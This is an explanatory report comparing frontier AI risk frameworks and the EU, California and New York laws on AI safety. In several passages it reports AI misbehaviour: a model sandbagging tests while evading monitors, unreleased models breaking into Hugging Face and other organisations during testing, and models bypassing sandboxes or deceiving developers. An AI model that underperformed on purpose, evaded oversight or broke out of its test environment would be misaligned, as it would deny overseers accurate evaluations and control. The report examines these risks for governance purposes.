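In 2023, OpenAI aimed to "go deep" in a few areas, which takes a lot of work. For each tracked category, it has to maintain a threat model and run automated tests before every covered release. If the results are unclear, it may commission expert red teaming or laboratory studies, and if the model crosses a threshold, it has to build and test safeguards. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it was releasing models more often, which leaves less time for this work. A company that tracked thirty risks this way would probably handle most of them badly.

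A short list of measurable risks also makes developers' promises easier to check. A promise to stop when a model becomes too manipulative does not constrain the developer if nobody can tell when that has happened.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the 2025 revision, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework "only applies to specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". He valued how the first version treated unknown unknowns as a threat category "without having to identify them first". OpenAI still broadly reviews new risks, with advice from outside experts. But under the 2025 criteria, someone has to describe how a danger would cause harm and find a way to test for it before OpenAI can track it.

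The criteria for tracking a risk most obviously exclude gradual harms. If millions of people slowly lost skills because they relied on AI, or automation pushed down wages over ten years, the total damage might exceed that of a large cyberattack. But it would not be instantaneous, governments could probably remedy some of it, and testers could not measure it in a model before release. Such risks therefore have no threshold that could delay a launch. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks for a similar reason, as it thought many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole.

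Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, is a harder problem because it can make all the other measurements unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sandbag in adversarial tests without the monitors noticing. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are weak evidence about what it does unprompted. If a model did hide its abilities, its scores in biology or cybersecurity would be too low, and the risks in those tracked categories would look smaller than they are. OpenAI chose its tracked categories partly because it could measure them, but it still treats sandbagging as a research category.

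Tracking more risks would not solve most of these problems, because a category with no usable test cannot block a release either. The objections apply more to reading the list as a summary of everything that could go badly wrong.

During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

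OpenAI's list had included cybersecurity since 2023, so it already covered the danger. In April 2025, OpenAI also wrote that strong cyber ability combined with long-range autonomy could let a model bypass measures such as sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run untrusted code. But it tracked only the first of those abilities. The breach suggests that it is a weakness to handle abilities one at a time, and to concentrate checks on release when a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. It provides little evidence on whether OpenAI should add more categories.

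### The revision OpenAI promised in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. It cited the breach and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

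In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. It had not done so by 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the 2025 framework to Astra and released the model two days after the announcement.

As of November, OpenAI still appeared not to have published a revision. It had written on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it was working on a framework to codify its use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses the three categories that the company chose to track in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical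 in cybersecurity and High in the other two, so it has reached at least the first threshold in all three. When OpenAI chose these categories, it said none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI has changed its practice faster than its framework. By August, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involved tools for any model at least as capable as its Sol models. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It had also tightened the isolation of its research systems. The 2025 framework does not include these measures.

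OpenAI keeps a second list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so OpenAI again lists manipulation, under another heading. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, with the *Frontier Governance Framework* applying parts of it.

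### How other developers' lists have changed

Developers borrow from one another. OpenAI said that it drew on Meta's Frontier AI Framework for its five criteria, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. The companies have still chosen different lists of risks to track.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 with thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025 it widened biosecurity to cover all CBRN weapons, removed autonomy as a separate area, and added an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that a model appears to cooperate while pursuing aims of its own. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had taken persuasion out of its framework. In April 2026 it added a second set of levels, called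 Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

The two companies were trying to identify severe risks from similar models in the same year, yet they made opposite decisions on manipulation, which shows how much judgement goes into these lists. Whether a company includes manipulation depends on how it defines severe harm and whether it thinks testing a model before release can provide useful evidence of how the model will influence people.

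Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is older than either framework. The first version, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which are graded sets of safeguards loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It addressed catastrophic misuse and models that could act autonomously. Version 2.0, in October 2024, tied the safeguards to specific thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research, and left cyber operations for further study. In March 2025 Anthropic added another CBRN threshold and split the AI research threshold in two. A smaller revision in May 2025 narrowed the security requirements but did not change the categories.

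Anthropic made larger changes in version 3.0, in February 2026. It separated the steps it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take, and organised the policy around chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published one that August. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory issued a framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI in July 2025 and assessed models in seven risk areas that same month. The laboratory's list is longer than most and treats several kinds of uncontrolled behaviour separately, including collusion between AI systems.

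Biological weapons appear on every list in the table below, and cyberattacks appear on nearly all of them. The lists differ most on manipulation and on how they divide the risks from models that act by themselves. Each row describes the version from the date shown, which is not always the newest.

| Developer | Version | Severe-risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Five research categories |
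| Anthropic | February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research and development |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | CBRN; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Meta | February 2025 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity |
| xAI | August 2025 | Malicious use, including biological, chemical and cyber; loss of control |
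| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | February 2025 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyberattacks; persuasion and manipulation; autonomous AI research; deception and scheming; self-replication; collusion |

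## Which risks the law requires developers to assess

Until 2025, a developer could stop tracking a risk by revising its own policy. Laws in the European Union and California now require the largest developers to assess certain risks, and a New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU and California both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only the EU names manipulation.

### The EU's four named risks

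The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice on how companies could meet these duties, and published it in July 2025. Companies can follow the code or show another way that they comply with the Act.

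The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the part on severe risks, includes a statement from the people who led the drafting. They had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

A company that follows the chapter must assess four "specified systemic risks":

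- CBRN weapons: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with them, or makes an attack much more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the search for software flaws.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

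Loss of control is the broadest of these risks. Its possible causes include deception, self-replication and AI systems that improve other AI systems. Developers' own frameworks often treat these causes separately.

### How a developer must look for further risks

The four named risks are a minimum. A developer must also list other risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chapter's examples go well beyond most companies' frameworks and include public mental health, privacy, discrimination, concentration of power and animal welfare. The developer must consider past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

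The developer then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products that use the model. The developer also considers the risk's speed and irreversibility. If a model gives biased hiring advice but much weaker models do the same, its developer could argue that the bias is not systemic, however many employers use the model. The EU's definition therefore covers only risks linked to advanced capabilities, and a developer may find no systemic risks beyond the four it started with.

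For each risk it identifies, the developer must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also needs a rule for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, the rule must use measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead, and hold back or withdraw the model where necessary.

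### What the EU receives and what it can enforce

Developers send most of the resulting paperwork to the AI Office rather than publishing it. A developer must hand over its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must normally also supply a Model Report, which explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which would help an outsider judge the quality of the test. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

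Developers must also report serious incidents. They have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The Act's duties for these models began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026, Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fines are for breaking the Act, since the code is voluntary. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall a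 model in extreme cases, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's security breaches, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

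Both companies were still testing the models when the breaches happened, and the Act exempts research. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act applies, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Bloomberg's sources thought the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Under the code, companies should assess risks throughout development, but the Commission would have to base any fine on the Act, not the code.

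### California's narrower definition

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

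The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
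- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The single-incident rule leaves out gradual harms such as the loss of skills. The wording on cyberattacks is also narrower than the EU's. An attack on a hospital appears to fall outside California's definition if a criminal directs the model through each step, because a human is overseeing the attack. The EU code would cover the same model if it made large attacks of that kind much easier.

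Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains their capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside evaluators. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They can include this information in a system card, a document that developers used to publish voluntarily.

The Act requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Internal use requires no report, but the framework must cover its catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law.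 A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without having to tell the public about its risks.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Few incidents qualify. A break-in that injures nobody and causes modest damage appears to count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and significantly raised the risk of catastrophe. Under the EU code, a serious cybersecurity breach qualifies even without such deception.

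Only California's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

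### New York's law from January 2027

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the act will require large developers to publish and follow risk frameworks, file disclosures and report incidents. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law, but the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

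Some key definitions in New York's RAISE Act match those in California's law. The main institutional difference is that the New York law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Both state laws could face federal challenges. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

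### OpenAI's legal list beside its own

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. It is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one OpenAI maintains for the EU. The table compares it with the Preparedness Framework.

| | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries | More than 50 deaths | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured |
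| Damage | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Covered, with three tiers | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered, but no tier of their own | Research category |
| Cyberattacks | Covered, with three tiers | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Part of loss of control | Tracked |
| Autonomy, deception and evading oversight | Part of loss of control, with exploratory tiers | Research categories |
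| Serious crimes by a model acting alone | Part of loss of control | Not a separate category |
| Harmful manipulation | Covered, but no tiers | Outside the framework |

The legal framework covers every risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Manipulation is the only major category found solely in the legal framework, but several risks that OpenAI only studies under its own framework fall within a formal category under the law.

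California's threshold for damage is hundreds of times lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would exceed California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. This may make less difference in practice than it seems, because OpenAI rates models by what they can do, and the same hacking ability could cause either amount of damage. OpenAI also mentions only deaths, while California's definition includes serious injuries, but OpenAI gives its figure as an example of severe harm, not a complete definition.

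OpenAI applies this framework to models it has released, but to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. This limit is notable because a breach began during internal testing.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind must publish frameworks under California's law too. The law doesn't require a separate document, so a company can use its main safety framework if that framework covers everything on the state's list.

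### Whether a legal list keeps a risk in place

Supporters of legal lists can argue that such lists stop a company from dropping a risk when it becomes inconvenient. Manipulation is a good test of this argument because OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk three months before the EU published its code, then put manipulation on its legal list. The code is most likely why OpenAI brought it back.

However, OpenAI added very little on manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory, has published no tiers, and has not yet estimated how likely or severe the risk is, as it has for the other three. The EU code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so the public version of OpenAI's framework appears to fall short. The AI Office receives a fuller version that may include the missing tiers, but outsiders cannot tell how manipulative a model would have to be before OpenAI held it back.

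OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with manipulation than testing beforehand. This objection is reasonable because an influence campaign's success depends partly on its audience and the number of fake accounts it uses. If the law requires a number anyway, a developer might comply by choosing an easy test that reveals little about the risk from real campaigns.

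California's law does not name manipulation, so it does not require developers to keep assessing that risk. It also lets developers choose their own thresholds and change them, as long as they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore still weaken its framework, but it is harder to do so quietly. Because a company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to keep its promises vague. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of the large developers, and a lower share for the rest.

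The EU has a better chance of checking more than developers' documents because it can test models itself, but it needs skilled people to do so. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

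## How test results lead to a capability rating and a release decision

The EU and California require developers to assess severe risks, but let them decide how a test result becomes a rating and when a rating should hold back a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that the companies' policies share, including conditions for halting development and the intention to bring out a model's full ability in tests. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets out its procedure step by step. Google DeepMind's procedure, as revised in April 2026, differs from OpenAI's at several points.

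### Testing the model

OpenAI applies the whole procedure only when a release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and an earlier report on safeguards does not already deal with the risk. That covers every frontier model it plans to release, and also agents that only its own staff will use, if they are substantially more capable than what came before. OpenAI may also retest an old model if it changes the release terms, for example by letting customers fine-tune the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, settles unclear cases.

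OpenAI often tests a different version of a model from the one customers will get. Refusals can hide an ability, so the company tests a version that almost never refuses, which may mean training a separate variant. It uses the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. If OpenAI planned to let anyone download the model, it would also test a fine-tuned version, since an attacker could fine-tune the model too. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because after the release somebody may find a better way to draw out its abilities.

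Google also assumes that attackers may try harder than its own testers. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doubts that any outsider will work harder than Google to get useful work out of its models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore allows the company to judge a model's ability to do AI research partly by how much the model speeds up Google's own researchers.

OpenAI runs automated tests first. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a rated level. These scores are proxies. For example, a model that can answer written questions about a failed experiment might still be unable to help a beginner rescue one.

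If the results are high or unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive". This might be red teaming by specialists, an evaluation by an outside organisation, or a laboratory study with human participants, which can measure uplift directly. If the model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that no more work is needed. Experts may therefore not look for an ability that an automated test has missed.

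Google sets its alert thresholds early enough to flag a model that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. If Google assesses a model in March and expects to do so again in September, the March test has to flag the model if it could reach the level before September. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and writes a response plan. If Google judges that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the plan can include raising the alert threshold. This makes sense when the threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets Google raise a threshold that a model has just crossed.

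Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It gives later versions a lighter check, and repeats the full assessment only if a version has meaningfully improved and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company runs a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic received the best overall grade.

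### From scores to a rating

OpenAI's staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group weighs the scores alongside how sound each test was and any other evidence, so two careful panels could rate the same model differently.

A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, for example by leading to many more attacks of a familiar type. It is rated Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, such as an attack that nobody could previously have carried out.

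In 2025, OpenAI removed the two lower levels of its 2023 framework, Low and Medium, because they played no part in how it ran the process. Mowshowitz wanted to keep them because they helped people think about how capable different models were. He accepted that they might look useless, since OpenAI would release a Medium model anyway and any decent model was by then at least Medium. The table of OpenAI's published ratings supports his case for keeping them. It shows two categories rising from Low to Medium between o1 and deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports. After April 2025, the ratings no longer distinguish a model just short of High from one far below it.

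| Model | Date | Biological and chemical (CBRN until April 2025) | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Model autonomy (AI self-improvement from April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Dropped | Below High |
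| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High | Below High | Dropped | Below High |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High | Below High | Dropped | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | High | Dropped | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | – | High | Dropped | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | Critical | Dropped | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | Dropped | High |

The rows for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra give the cybersecurity rating only.

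### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI gave some of these ratings without having shown that the model was that capable. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal test results and expert assessments.

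Normally a model keeps the lower rating until the evidence shows that it has crossed a threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" designation, the developer treats the model as having crossed the threshold until the evidence shows otherwise. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed it. A company that waits for proof will release the model with ordinary safeguards, while a company that has to rule out the danger will add stronger ones.

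One reason to do this is that tests give only a lower bound on ability. Another is that models can reach a test's maximum score. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks on known software flaws, so that test cannot measure how much further its ability goes. The two possible mistakes also differ in severity. If OpenAI is too strict, the system may interrupt legitimate work, as OpenAI warned would sometimes happen with Astra, but if it is too lax, the harm may be impossible to undo.

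In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI's first High ratings, for ChatGPT agent in biology and GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity, were also precautionary. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that by December 2025 the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk.

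The drawback is that a reader who sees "High" cannot tell whether the tests showed that the model has the ability or only failed to rule it out. A developer that has already taken the precaution also has less reason to find out. OpenAI kept testing Astra, however, and confirmed the Critical rating 25 days after the first announcement.

### From a rating to a release

A capability rating describes what a model could do if someone misused it and there were no safeguards. The risk that remains after safeguards depends on who can use the model, what it refuses, and how quickly the developer notices abuse. Google calls these inherent risk and residual risk. In 2025, OpenAI changed how it connects the two. Applying the old and new rules to the same imaginary model shows the effect.

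Suppose tests show that the model is at High in biology without safeguards. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would add filters, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and rate it again. OpenAI could then release the model if its rating fell to Medium. If the rating stayed at High, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not release it.

Under the 2025 rule, the model keeps its High rating. OpenAI lists the plausible ways the release could lead to severe harm, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to measure whether they work and how well they must work. The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest a narrower release, such as one limited to vetted users. The same model could therefore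 reach the public under either rule, though it would be rated Medium under the 2023 rule and High under the 2025 rule.

OpenAI now describes re-running capability tests on a model with safeguards as "flawed". The model can get a low score by refusing the test questions, even though a user with a good jailbreak can still get the answers. The score also doesn't reflect safeguards outside the model, such as closing the accounts of people who misuse it.

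The newer rule is sounder but harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI gives them its conclusion that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk instead of a second rating, and the framework doesn't define that phrase numerically. On a set of jailbreak tests, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to handle the requests it doesn't refuse, so the release decision depended on how well all the safeguards worked together.

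The consequences of a High rating also differ by category. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must protect the model from theft and, before an external release, from misuse. In cybersecurity, it must also guard against the model acting harmfully on its own if staff will use it on a large scale. In AI self-improvement, the framework's specific guidelines for High require only security controls. GPT-6.2 Astra's new High rating in that category therefore added much less to what OpenAI had to do than a High rating in biology would have.

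### The promise to halt at Critical

OpenAI's 2025 rule for a Critical model is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified any. Astra was the first test of whether OpenAI would follow the rule.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. In August it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls, and OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. Four days later it declared Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards good enough for release.

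The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) objected that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards "at the moment of need" instead of drawing on existing standards. Judging by the document, the criticism is fair. Outsiders had no standard written in advance against which to compare the new measures, although OpenAI described many of them in August, before the formal designation, and those descriptions could be treated as the missing specification. The slowdown was real, but it was not the complete halt that a reader of the framework might have expected.

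The group also pointed out that the Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, leaves out the promise to stop at Critical. That stricter promise is in the Preparedness Framework, which the company enforces itself.

### Google's levels and Anthropic's

Google's Critical Capability Levels mark the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. The newer Tracked Capability Levels are lower and concern "significant" harm. So far Google has defined them for CBRN weapons and for misalignment, where the level covers stealth and a model's awareness of its situation.

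A model that reaches neither kind of level counts as acceptable. If it reaches one, Google assesses the remaining risk in proportion to the level. For a Critical level, the assessment also draws on a safety case. For the tracked level on misalignment, Google can accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous, though tendencies are harder to test than capabilities.

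Google requires less than OpenAI for models still in development. Its rule on deployment safeguards covers external releases and, for AI research and misalignment, high-risk internal use, but not further development at any capability level. Its recommendations on security against theft do cover further development, but Google can accept a lower security level than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

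Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a model that reached a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next AI Safety Level, and Anthropic would hold back or restrict the model until those safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, weakened that link because Anthropic does not promise to take the most demanding steps it recommends for the whole industry if it would be acting alone. Anthropic now makes the overall argument about its models in periodic Risk Reports, where it weighs the models' abilities and its safeguards together.

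| Policy | Levels | What holds back a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Low, Medium, High, Critical | A rating of High or Critical after safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High, Critical | Safeguards that do not sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Google, April 2026 | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Remaining risk that Google judges unacceptable, or inadequate security |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | AI Safety Levels | Safeguards below the level that the model's abilities require |
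| Anthropic, February 2026 | No fixed ladder for release | Anthropic's judgement of the overall risk |

Developers are relying less on fixed rules and more on judgements supported by argument. This suits a field in which tests keep going out of date, but it makes the choice of who judges more important.

### When a competitor releases without safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust, and possibly lower, the level of protection it requires in a risk category if another company releases a High or Critical model in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are.

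The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's model adds little marginal risk if an attacker can already download an equally capable model with no protection. Strict filters would then inconvenience honest users and stop few attacks. Google similarly considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models in its ordinary release decisions, and warns that some measures do little for society unless every relevant company adopts them.

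The requirement to be "more protective than the other AI developer" is weak because it is relative. If a rival has one layer of protection, OpenAI could meet it with two, even if it previously thought five were necessary. A second poorly protected model can also add to the danger, because attackers banned by the first company can switch to it. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met. The duty to announce the change is a better protection, since outsiders would at least know when to object.

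Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even when this clause is not used. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly that it has done so.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. This same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a launch by delaying its advice.

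OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee has belonged to the nonprofit since the company restructured in October 2025, and the committee can require changes or stop a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. He did not identify the models in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes.

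The group doubts that the committee can keep up. The committee's members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The committee can refuse to approve a model it has doubts about, but it relies heavily on the company for the information that would raise those doubts.

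Google also keeps these decisions inside the company. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it assigned response plans to internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to elect directors.

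### Safety cases and reviews before release

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case like those already used in aviation and nuclear power.

In a safety case, the developer makes a specific claim, such as "this model cannot reach the internet during training", explains why it should hold, and supplies evidence for each part of the explanation. The developer has to show that a particular activity with the model is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against going ahead. Capability tests, by contrast, check whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings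 unexpected behaviour.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company reviews the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

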